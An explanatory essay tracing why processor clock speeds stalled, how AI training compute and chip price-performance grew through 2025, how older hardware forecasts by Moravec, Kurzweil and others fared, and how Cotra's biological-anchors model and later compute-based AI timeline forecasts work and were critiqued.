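Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, although the forecasters of the 1990s had assumed that ordinary processors would keep getting faster at roughly the same rate. Computing kept getting cheaper, but mainly for work that can be split into many pieces and done at once. AI training is such work, and developers also spent far more on it, so the compute used to train the largest models grew much faster than chips improved. By the end of 2025, hardware had roughly reached the level that Moravec forecast for the 2020s, while Kurzweil's curve was hundreds of times too high.

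### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes per second. Dennard's rule let chip makers raise the clock with each generation without extra heat, as long as they lowered the voltage in step with the size of the transistors. The heat from a chip is roughly proportional to

*number of transistors × capacitance of each × voltage² × clock frequency*

where capacitance is the charge a transistor takes up per volt. Halving every dimension fits four times as many transistors on the same area and halves the capacitance of each. What happens to the heat then depends on the voltage and the clock:

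| Voltage | Clock | Heat from a chip of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | Doubled | Unchanged (Dennard's rule) |
| Unchanged | Doubled | Four times as much |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Twice as much |

Manufacturers departed from Dennard's scaling rule long before it failed. From the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, they raised clock speeds faster and lowered voltages more slowly than the rule prescribed, according to *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016). *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) reports that microprocessors of the early 1990s already gave off more heat per unit of area than a hot plate's coil, and that heat per unit of area kept rising for about ten more years.

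Then the supply voltage could hardly fall any further. A transistor switches on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, so the supply voltage has to stay well above that threshold. But a transistor with a low threshold never switches off completely, and lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt increases the leakage about tenfold or more. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains that Dennard's rule ignored both the threshold voltage and the leakage. The rule broke down around 2006.

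Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) puts clock speeds at 3 GHz in 2008 and 5 to 6 GHz in 2022, which is at most one doubling in fourteen years. Transistors kept shrinking, so Moore's law in the narrow sense continued to hold after the speed gains people associated with it had slowed.

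### Many units, shorter numbers

Chip makers used the extra transistors to build several processors, or cores, on one chip. If a core can run at half the clock speed on 70 percent of the voltage, two such cores take as many steps per second as one full-speed core and use about half the power (2 × ½ × 0.7² = 0.49). The first multicore chips had two cores, and some now have dozens (*General-Purpose Multicore Architectures*, 2024).

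Extra cores help only if the program can use them. If a tenth of its steps have to happen one after another, no number of cores will make it more than ten times as fast. Moravec's MIPS measured speed that almost any program could use, but most of the growth since 2005 helps only programs that can run many steps at the same time.

Training a neural network avoids the restriction because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate the entries of the result independently. GPUs, originally built to draw images, have many small units for that kind of arithmetic. Neural networks also tolerate rounding errors, so they can use numbers with fewer digits. Halving the number of digits reduces the area of a multiplication circuit to about a quarter, so more circuits fit on a chip.

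AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current boom in neural networks, benefited from running on GPUs and from using 32-bit rather than 64-bit numbers. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) compares the GPU that AlexNet's developers used with an Intel processor of the time. With 32-bit numbers, the GPU could do 1.6 trillion operations per second and the processor 240 billion, so the GPU was nearly seven times as fast. With 64-bit numbers, it would have been less than twice as fast. Nvidia dropped 16-bit arithmetic from its chips around 2003 and brought it back in 2016, and newer chips also work with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

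Designers also added tensor cores, units that only multiply small blocks of numbers. According to Epoch AI, raw operations per second on GPUs had grown only about 20 percent a year, and tensor cores and shorter number formats provided further gains. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit performance grew 36 percent a year.

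*Transformative AI and Compute* uses Thompson and Spanuth's terms to describe the result as a fast lane and a slow lane. Tasks with enough demand to justify their own chips are in the fast lane, and all others must use general-purpose processors.

In 2017, AI Impacts estimated that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century, but that in recent years a tenfold gain took 10 to 16 years. It used peak speeds for 32-bit arithmetic and scores from Passmark, a benchmark for personal computers. A later AI Impacts study of GPU prices found that the rate depended heavily on the kind of arithmetic. At the rates it measured over roughly the same few years, a tenfold gain would take about 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and 5 years for 16-bit operations done as the combined multiply-and-add steps that the newest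 chips did best.

### How fast training compute grew

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the measurement that made training compute a standard subject of AI forecasting. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* covers well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, and it estimates the total in two ways. For AlexNet, the first way counts the arithmetic:

*1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-adds × 2 operations each × 3 = 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP*

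The factor of 3 covers running the network forward and then working backward to correct it. The second way starts from the hardware, where two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations per second, would do 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations in five and a half days at an assumed third of that peak. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a trend that spans a factor of 300,000.

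OpenAI found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling about every two years until 2012, though these older estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude. OpenAI attributed the growth since 2012 mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100.

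Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that he expected the trend to end within 3.5 to 10 years, even if someone spent 1 percent of US national income on it. The fast growth ended almost immediately. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017, the largest training run of July 2025 would have used about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest that Epoch AI lists for that month, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of almost 50,000.

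Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 milestone systems and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. From late 2015, they also identified a separate group of very large models from companies with unusually large budgets. Compute for this group doubled about every ten months. When they restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so their data largely agree with OpenAI's. OpenAI's trend was steep because its data began with ordinary models and ended with a few very large ones.

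AlphaGo Zero was an especially awkward endpoint for OpenAI's trend. In the 2022 data, it remained the largest training run for almost four years. Epoch AI has more recently listed it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/200 of what OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies. The most likely reason is a change in what counts as training, since most of the program's compute went into playing games against itself to generate data. But the early growth doesn't depend on this one program. On the same list, Google's translation system of September 2016 used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which still implies a doubling every 3.5 months since AlexNet.

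In 2024, with three times as many estimates, Epoch AI dropped its separate category for giant models and counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest at its release. Excluding the Go programs, frontier compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but only 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. One possible explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP, after which they needed large purpose-built clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation and can date the slowdown only to between October 2016 and August 2019.

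| Measurement | Systems and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Large, well-known results, 2012 to 2017 | about 11-fold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | All milestones, 2012 to 2022 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at release, after 2018 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

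The figure in the last row has a 90 percent interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. It probably doesn't indicate a new acceleration, because it covers only language models, which grew unusually fast until they caught up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020.

Epoch AI tested its 2024 growth rates by starting from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and came out in May 2020. Growth of four to five times a year predicts between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test because GPT-4 was among the models used to estimate the rates. Using only data from before GPT-3 gives a wider range of growth rates, from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, and predictions from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵. Grok 4 is a better test because it came out a year after the estimate. The same calculation predicts 4 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ for July 2025, and Grok 4's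 5 × 10²⁶ is within that range.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

A training run's compute is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the length of the run, times the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to the first three for 63 frontier models released since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the total growth |
|---|---|---|
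| More chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. Multiplied together, the three factors grow 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth in training compute, because developers don't disclose every figure for every model. For models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI left out the fraction of peak speed because only 22 models had an estimate of it, and among those it appeared to grow just 1.1-fold a year.

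Compounded over seven years, faster chips alone would have increased training compute about 11-fold, while the measured trend increases it about 22,000-fold. Some of the 11-fold gain comes from the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers rather than from better manufacturing, because Epoch AI used each chip's speed in the number format that developers trained with. Starting the data in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year, perhaps because it includes more of that switch.

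The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, close to the 2.4-fold growth expected from using more and faster chips. GPT-3's two-week training run would have taken less than two hours on xAI's Colossus. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 GPUs used in a Google experiment in 2016 with the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

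Faster chips also cost more, so a forecaster who cares about budgets has to separate growth in spending from growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows 5-fold a year, the compute each dollar buys must grow about 1.4-fold, and rising spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth. Kurzweil and Moravec plotted the computing power that a fixed $1,000 would buy, and such a curve would have left out most of the increase in what the largest AI projects could do.

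### What a dollar has bought since 2023

In August 2026 Epoch AI published a new measurement showing that price-performance grew 49 percent a year, the rate used earlier to value old chips. The measurement covers 24 kinds of AI chip. For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined speed of all the chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sold in larger numbers therefore count for more.

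The chips work with numbers of different lengths, so their performance is measured in bit-operations per second, which is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. One 16-bit operation therefore counts as two 8-bit operations. A dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025.

The 49 percent is the slope of a trend through all twelve quarters, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. It averages over a period of almost no improvement until mid-2024, when buyers still mostly chose Nvidia's H100, and the yearly doubling after they moved to Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2025 were on average 91 percent better value than those bought in 2024.

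A straight line fitted to the series rises faster than Epoch AI's longer-run estimate of 37 percent a year, partly because the values stay low for the first half and then climb. From the first quarter to the last, price-performance rose 2.5-fold in two and three quarter years, or only 40 percent a year. Three years is also a short period for a product that improves in generations, and this one happens to include a big step near its end.

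The two kinds of estimate also measure different things. A longer series usually compares chip models regardless of how many were sold. For its earlier figures, Epoch AI included each GPU's share of the price of an eight-GPU server and corrected for inflation with a price index for the data industry. The new measurement includes only the price of the chip or module and corrects for inflation with consumer prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses consumer prices but counts 32-bit operations, although modern AI training mostly uses numbers with fewer bits.

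The number format alone can change the measured rate as much as the period studied does. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) found that the cost of 16-bit computing on data-centre GPUs fell 30 percent a year, so a dollar bought 43 percent more computing each year. When each chip was rated at the shortest format it supports, the cost fell 41 percent a year, and a dollar bought 69 percent more. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) used 32-bit numbers and found that speed grew 51.4 percent a year while prices rose 14.8 percent, which implies about 32 percent more speed per dollar each year.

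The 37 percent rate may not be the right long-run figure either. Measured in Epoch AI's bit-operations, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is again a gain of 49 percent a year. But this compares only two chips, and a different pair would give a different rate. For a ten-year forecast, any annual rate from 30 to 50 percent is defensible, and cost-effectiveness would end up about four times as high at 50 percent as at 30 percent.

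### The old forecasts against the chips of 2025

Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, before 2030. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar is equivalent to 1.75 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second for $1,000. By the quarterly figures, the average chip passed Moravec's level around the beginning of 2025.

For 2025, Kurzweil's formula predicts 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 (the exponent is 6 × 3.4^1.25 − 11, or 16.7), nearly 300 times the measured value. At the end of the year, the prediction reaches 10¹⁷, about 600 times the measured value.

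The same method can check most of the other forecasts from the 1980s to the 2000s:

| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 to 2030 | About 2 × 10¹³ (16-bit) in 2016 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 before 2030 | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ (8-bit) at the end of 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Fastest supercomputer at 10¹⁴ by 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
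| Bostrom, 1998 | Fastest supercomputer at 10¹⁷ by 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Nordhaus, 2002 | 10¹⁵ for $2,000 by 2025 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ (8-bit) at the end of 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 in 2023 | Not reached by the end of 2025 |

The value for 2016 comes from the P100, which delivered one thirty-seventh of the GB300's bit-operations per dollar. Bostrom's forecasts need no such conversion, because the supercomputer ranking has used the same benchmark throughout. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and the US machine Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. That is a doubling every 15 months from his starting point in 1997, halfway between the two rates he had tried. But supercomputers, like AI training runs, also grew because their builders spent more and used more processors, so the accuracy of his forecasts is weak evidence of how much computing a fixed budget could buy.

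The success of Moravec's forecast depends a good deal on the unit used to measure computing power. An 8-bit operation is a single step of arithmetic on a very small number, whereas an instruction on the computers he had in mind could also fetch data, compare values or control which instruction ran next. His requirement came from image-processing programs, which mostly do simple sums on small numbers, so the comparison suits his estimate better than it would suit most others. The conversion to 8-bit operations is also partly theoretical, because a chip that reaches its highest rating with 4-bit numbers may do fewer 8-bit operations than the division suggests.

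The bit-operation figure is also a peak speed for the price of the chip alone. *To Store or To Regenerate?* prices an Nvidia B200 at $40,000 for 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so $1,000 buys 5.6 × 10¹³, about half of Moravec's 10¹⁴. If the rest of the computer costs as much as the chip and programs achieve a third of peak speed, the fraction OpenAI assumed for GPUs in 2018, $1,000 buys only 9 × 10¹². At 49 percent growth a year, that would reach 10¹⁴ in late 2031. Adjusting for inflation moves the date to early 2030, because $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2025. On this strict reading, the date falls within months of Moravec's deadline, provided that recent growth continues. A generous reading puts it about five years before the deadline.

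He was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected chip makers to turn to new switches based on the wave nature of electrons, but they put more processing units of a familiar kind on each chip and had them calculate with numbers that have fewer bits. He also pictured the power in a home computer. Each chip in Epoch AI's average sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so someone with $1,000 has to rent a share of one.

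A chip's peak arithmetic speed can also mislead, because the chip is often idle until data arrives. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an index, introduced in November 2026, of capacity to run finished models. It also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Recent chips have therefore improved more for this kind of work than their arithmetic ratings indicate.

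None of these corrections brings hardware up to Kurzweil's curve. Adjusting for inflation would reduce the gap from a factor of nearly 300 to about 150, but counting the whole computer, or using realistic speeds or longer numbers, would widen it again. The average chip of late 2025 matched what his formula gives for mid-2017, so hardware was about eight years behind his forecast.

His assumption of accelerating growth accounts for less than half of this error. If the formula had kept its doubling time at the 2000 value of 1.2 years, it would have predicted that $1,000 would buy about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2025, which is still 25 times too high. The assumed acceleration contributes the other factor of 11. From the formula's value for 2000 to the chips of late 2025, the actual doubling time was about 1.6 years, even with the most favourable number format. A forecaster in 2000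 who rejected the assumed acceleration and extrapolated the latest rate would therefore also have been wrong, because that rate was unusually fast.

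## 2020 to 2026: forecasts built on how much compute training would need

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast when a computer could run as fast as the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when somebody could afford to train a system with comparable abilities. Training such a system takes far more compute than running it, but a large developer can also spend far more than $1,000. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave a median date of about 2052. When she circulated it for comment, she warned that the numbers were still in flux.

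Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as a model that, once many copies are running, changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when the compute to train such a model would become affordable, first assuming 2020 methods and then allowing for better ones.

### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra took her figure for the brain from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match it, given the right software. That is ten times Moravec's estimate. Nobody knows how the brain's speed translates into a training requirement, so she used six anchors and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, in a guide to the report, lists these medians:

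| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training with 1 to 1,000 seconds of data per example | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
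| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | | 10% |

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher, because she reasoned that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A requirement near 10²⁴ would also have meant that systems like AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, were already close to transformative, which they clearly weren't.

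For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average animal had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm. The total of 10⁴¹ operations equals roughly 10⁴ operations per second for each animal over hundreds of millions of years.

The three neural network anchors have 65 percent of the weight. They assume a model that does about as much computation as a brain while it handles the same amount of information, and they estimate how much data it would need:

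*training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples*

Multiplying 10¹⁶ FLOP per second by 30 seconds per example and 3 × 10¹⁴ examples gives a training requirement of about 10³² FLOP. The seconds per example are the "horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that answers questions about single sentences can learn from each sentence. If a model is learning to run a company and its results are clear only after a year, its horizon is a year. The compute required grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

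The genome anchor treats the genome as what evolution trained. The genome has few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it needs fewer examples, but each example takes years because testing a genome takes a whole life.

### When could anyone afford it?

Cotra then projected how much compute the largest training run could use. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years until it levelled off near 10²⁴. Hardware had recently improved more slowly than that, but the faster historical trend had lasted longer and survived several changes of technology. She also expected chips designed for neural networks to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold. She called these the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's forecasts.

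She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, with spending doubling about every two years. She based the 2040 figure on her view that a company could by then put hundreds of billions into a project to build a transformative model, and that the whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the final run. She capped spending at 1 percent of the largest economy's annual output, with the Manhattan and Apollo projects in mind.

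Her third trend was algorithmic progress. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers. She expected slower progress on a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimize something nobody has built yet, so she assumed a halving every two to three and a half years. She capped the total gain at a factor of 10,000 for the long-horizon anchor, 100,000 for the evolution anchor, and less for anchors that already had low requirements.

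### The year 2050, worked through

A simplified version of the calculation shows how these parts combine. By 2050 the price trend has had 25 years, or ten doublings, so a dollar buys about 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending has reached its cap by then. The US economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020, and growing at the 3 percent a year that Cotra assumed, it produces about $51 trillion in 2050, so the largest run can cost $510 billion. If the compute needed halves every three years from 2020, better methods add a factor of about 1,000:

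*4.1 × 10²⁰ × 5.1 × 10¹¹ × 1,000 ≈ 2 × 10³⁵*

A developer in 2050 could therefore do what would have taken 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2020. The chance that this is enough depends on the anchor. Suppose that the uncertainty around each median is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (Cotra gave each anchor its own curve):

| Anchor | Weight | Chance that 2 × 10³⁵ is enough | Contribution |
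|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | nearly 100% | 5 points |
| Short horizon | 15% | 95% | 14 points |
| Genome | 10% | 88% | 9 points |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 66% | 20 points |
| Long horizon | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
| Evolution | 10% | under 1% | 0 points |
| None of these | 10% | 0% | 0 points |

The total is 52 percent. Cotra's full model gives 47 percent for 2050, 8 percent for 2030 and 78 percent for 2100, and passes 50 percent in 2052. She rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, since regulation or other obstacles could intervene, and too low for late ones, since researchers would probably find other routes by then.

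### Which inputs move the date

The same simplified model shows what happens when one input changes:

| Change | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Hardware stops getting cheaper in 2025 | 21% |
| Methods stop improving in 2020 | 21% |
| The largest run still costs $1 billion | 24% |
| All neural network weight on the short horizon | 76% |
| All neural network weight on the long horizon | 27% |

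The three trends matter about equally because each multiplies the available compute by several hundred to a thousand. The horizon matters as much, and Cotra called it the largest source of uncertainty. But *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 critique, notes that she spent most of her time on the requirement, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the trends.

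In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions, and 89 experts predicted trends including computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model. The probability for 2050 fell from 46 percent to about 20 percent, and the median date moved to around 2090. The biggest difference came from spending, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years, compared with every two to two and a half years in Cotra's model.

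The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that figure when Hadshar wrote in July 2023. The superforecasters' figure for compute per dollar was also too low by then. One team noticed that five of its eight members had used faulty price data. The superforecasters also didn't accept the rest of Cotra's model. With their inputs, it gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75 percent. That question defined transformative AI as world output growing more than 15 percent in a year, so part of the gap may come from that definition.

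### Extending the historical trend instead

In 2022 Epoch AI replaced Cotra's three trends with a single one, the compute used in past training runs. That compute had been doubling every six months, and Epoch AI assumed that budget limits would eventually return it to the 20-month doubling time seen before 2010. It gave a weight of 75 percent to the fast growth lasting another 8 years, 20 percent to 12 years and 5 percent to 18 years. In each case growth then slows gradually, and halfway through the slowdown compute doubles about every 11 months.

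Epoch AI put Cotra's median requirement at 10³⁴·⁴ FLOP. In 10,000 simulations, the largest training run passed that level around August 2046, with a 95 percent interval from June 2039 to July 2060. It passed the lowest anchor in 2030 and the highest in 2072. These dates look earlier than Cotra's even though they include no algorithmic progress.

But they assume enormous spending. At Cotra's hardware prices, a training run of that size in August 2046 would cost about $140 trillion, three times what she expected the whole US economy to produce that year. Even if a dollar bought ten times as much computing, the run would cost $14 trillion. Epoch AI called its result a projection rather than a prediction and acknowledged that growth might slow once budgets could rise only as fast as the economy. Under Cotra's spending cap, the date would be decades later.

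The projection was too low in the short run. It gave 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2025, with an upper end of 1.4 × 10²⁶, but Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ that July.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Besides making the comparison with the brain's power consumption, he argued that evolution and human researchers look for designs in different ways, so the compute that evolution used is a poor guide to how much researchers will need. That amount depends on which methods they know. A discovery could lower it by many orders of magnitude, and outsiders can't see how close a laboratory is to making one. He concluded that placing the requirement somewhere between the compute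 used in a human lifetime and in all of evolution doesn't help to predict when AGI will arrive.

Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an imaginary dialogue Yudkowsky wrote between himself and Open Philanthropy. The foundation's spokesman points out that the same method would also have given a date around 2050 in earlier years. Yudkowsky answers that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

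Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report didn't make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses critics had found but still thought the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. He argued that if developers can afford to repeat something like evolution's search by brute force within this century, it is hard to insist that transformative AI must be centuries away. On his blog Cold Takes, he called the method less trustworthy than climate models but still the best available way to estimate a date.

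Cotra's report already contained a similar answer. Training one huge model with 2020 methods is an unusually crude approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives. Someone may well find a better approach first, which is why she thought her forecasting model's probabilities for later dates were too low.

Alexander also suggested that a discovery might just be a large amount of algorithmic progress. A program could in principle play Go by searching every possible game, so everything Go programmers have learned amounts to ways of playing with less compute. On this view, Cotra's model already includes discoveries, but it assumes they steadily halve the compute needed every few years. Yudkowsky argued that discoveries don't arrive on a schedule.

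Karnofsky's reply seems right about what the report can support, but it offers only an upper bound, and most readers wanted the median. The bound also holds only if the crude route would work with that much compute. Yudkowsky was right that the date would probably be earlier than 2050, as even Cotra came to think, but his prediction about future forecasts has been less accurate. Cotra's forecast was 30 years away in 2020 and 18 years away in 2022, because she had moved the date from 2050 to 2040.

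### Ten years off the forecast

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy. She had based her prices on Nvidia's V100 chip, which was already being replaced by one two to three times as powerful per dollar. She had used public rental prices, although big companies pay a third to a half as much. She had also assumed that developers achieve a third of a chip's peak speed, when they were getting closer to half. Together these corrections raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nearly ten times her original figure. After a fall in technology shares, however, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was slightly less likely.

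In the simplified model, making hardware ten times cheaper makes the medium-horizon requirement affordable only about four years earlier. Most of the ten-year revision must therefore have other causes, and a lower compute requirement mattered more than cheaper chips. Cotra now thought that a model able to automate AI research would be enough, since it could help to produce everything else, and that short-horizon training might suffice to create it. She had also seen language models improve faster than she expected.

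### A requirement without the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023 uses the performance of language models to estimate how much compute training would need. It starts from a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's errors in predicting text to the compute used to train it. Nobody could distinguish a perfect model's text from human writing, but each token (a word or part of a word) from an imperfect model gives a little evidence that a model wrote it. The scaling law predicts how that evidence shrinks with more compute.

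If each token carries an average amount of evidence *d*, a perfect judge who starts out undecided needs roughly

*ln(19) ÷ d*

tokens to become 95 percent sure, because 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. People are worse judges, so the method multiplies the length by a "slowdown factor". The forecaster then picks a length that matters, such as a research paper. If a model can write whole papers that experts can't tell from human ones, it can presumably do the work that goes into them.

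DeepMind published a scaling law with its Chinchilla language model in 2022. The law puts *d* at about 0.25 after 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training, and halving *d* takes about 90 times as much compute. For a paper of 10,000 tokens and judges who are ten times slower than a perfect one, the requirement is about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. If the judges are a hundred times slower, it is 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Nobody has a good measurement of this slowdown factor, which makes it as troublesome as Cotra's horizon.

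The result is meant as an upper bound, since a system could do excellent research while writing in a style immediately recognizable as a machine's. The method answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because its curve describes machines that exist. But it extrapolates that curve millions to trillions of times beyond the training runs behind it. It also assumes that imitating a paper takes the same ability as doing the research, though a system could write a fluent account of an experiment that never took place.

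### When AI helps with the research

Cotra assumed that hardware and methods improve at a fixed rate. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modeled AI systems as speeding up that progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that his model takes the training requirement from biological anchors and divides research on hardware and software into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of these tasks. This adds to the research effort and raises effective compute further.

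The most important input is the gap in effective compute between a system that can do 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and one that can do all of them. Davidson's central estimate was four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, close to the model's initial rate, crossing the gap would take ten years. His headline result, according to Astral Codex Ten, was about three years. In the model, developers cross the gap faster because investment jumps once AI is visibly profitable and because AI does a growing share of the research.

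Progress afterwards depends on the returns to research. Davidson assumed that each doubling of cumulative research input yields 1.25 doublings in software efficiency. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips. Because the assumed return is above one, each doubling of efficiency would then come sooner than the last, and Davidson expected clearly superhuman systems within a year. If the return were below one, software progress would slow unless hardware kept growing.

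The feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. The change is moderate because AI contributes little to research until it is close to AGI. The model's weak points are that it treats the share of tasks AI can do as one smooth quantity and assumes that laboratories use new systems without delay.

### What the inputs got wrong

By 2025 several of Cotra's inputs could be checked. Her price and spending figures imply a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, close to what Grok 4 used. For a forecast made five years earlier, that is remarkably good, though two errors may have cancelled out, given that she later thought a dollar would buy ten times as much. The growth rates she assumed from 2025 onwards look much too low:

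| Growth per year | Cotra, from 2025 | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.4- to 1.5-fold |
| Spending on the largest runs | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Gain from better methods | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | about 3-fold |

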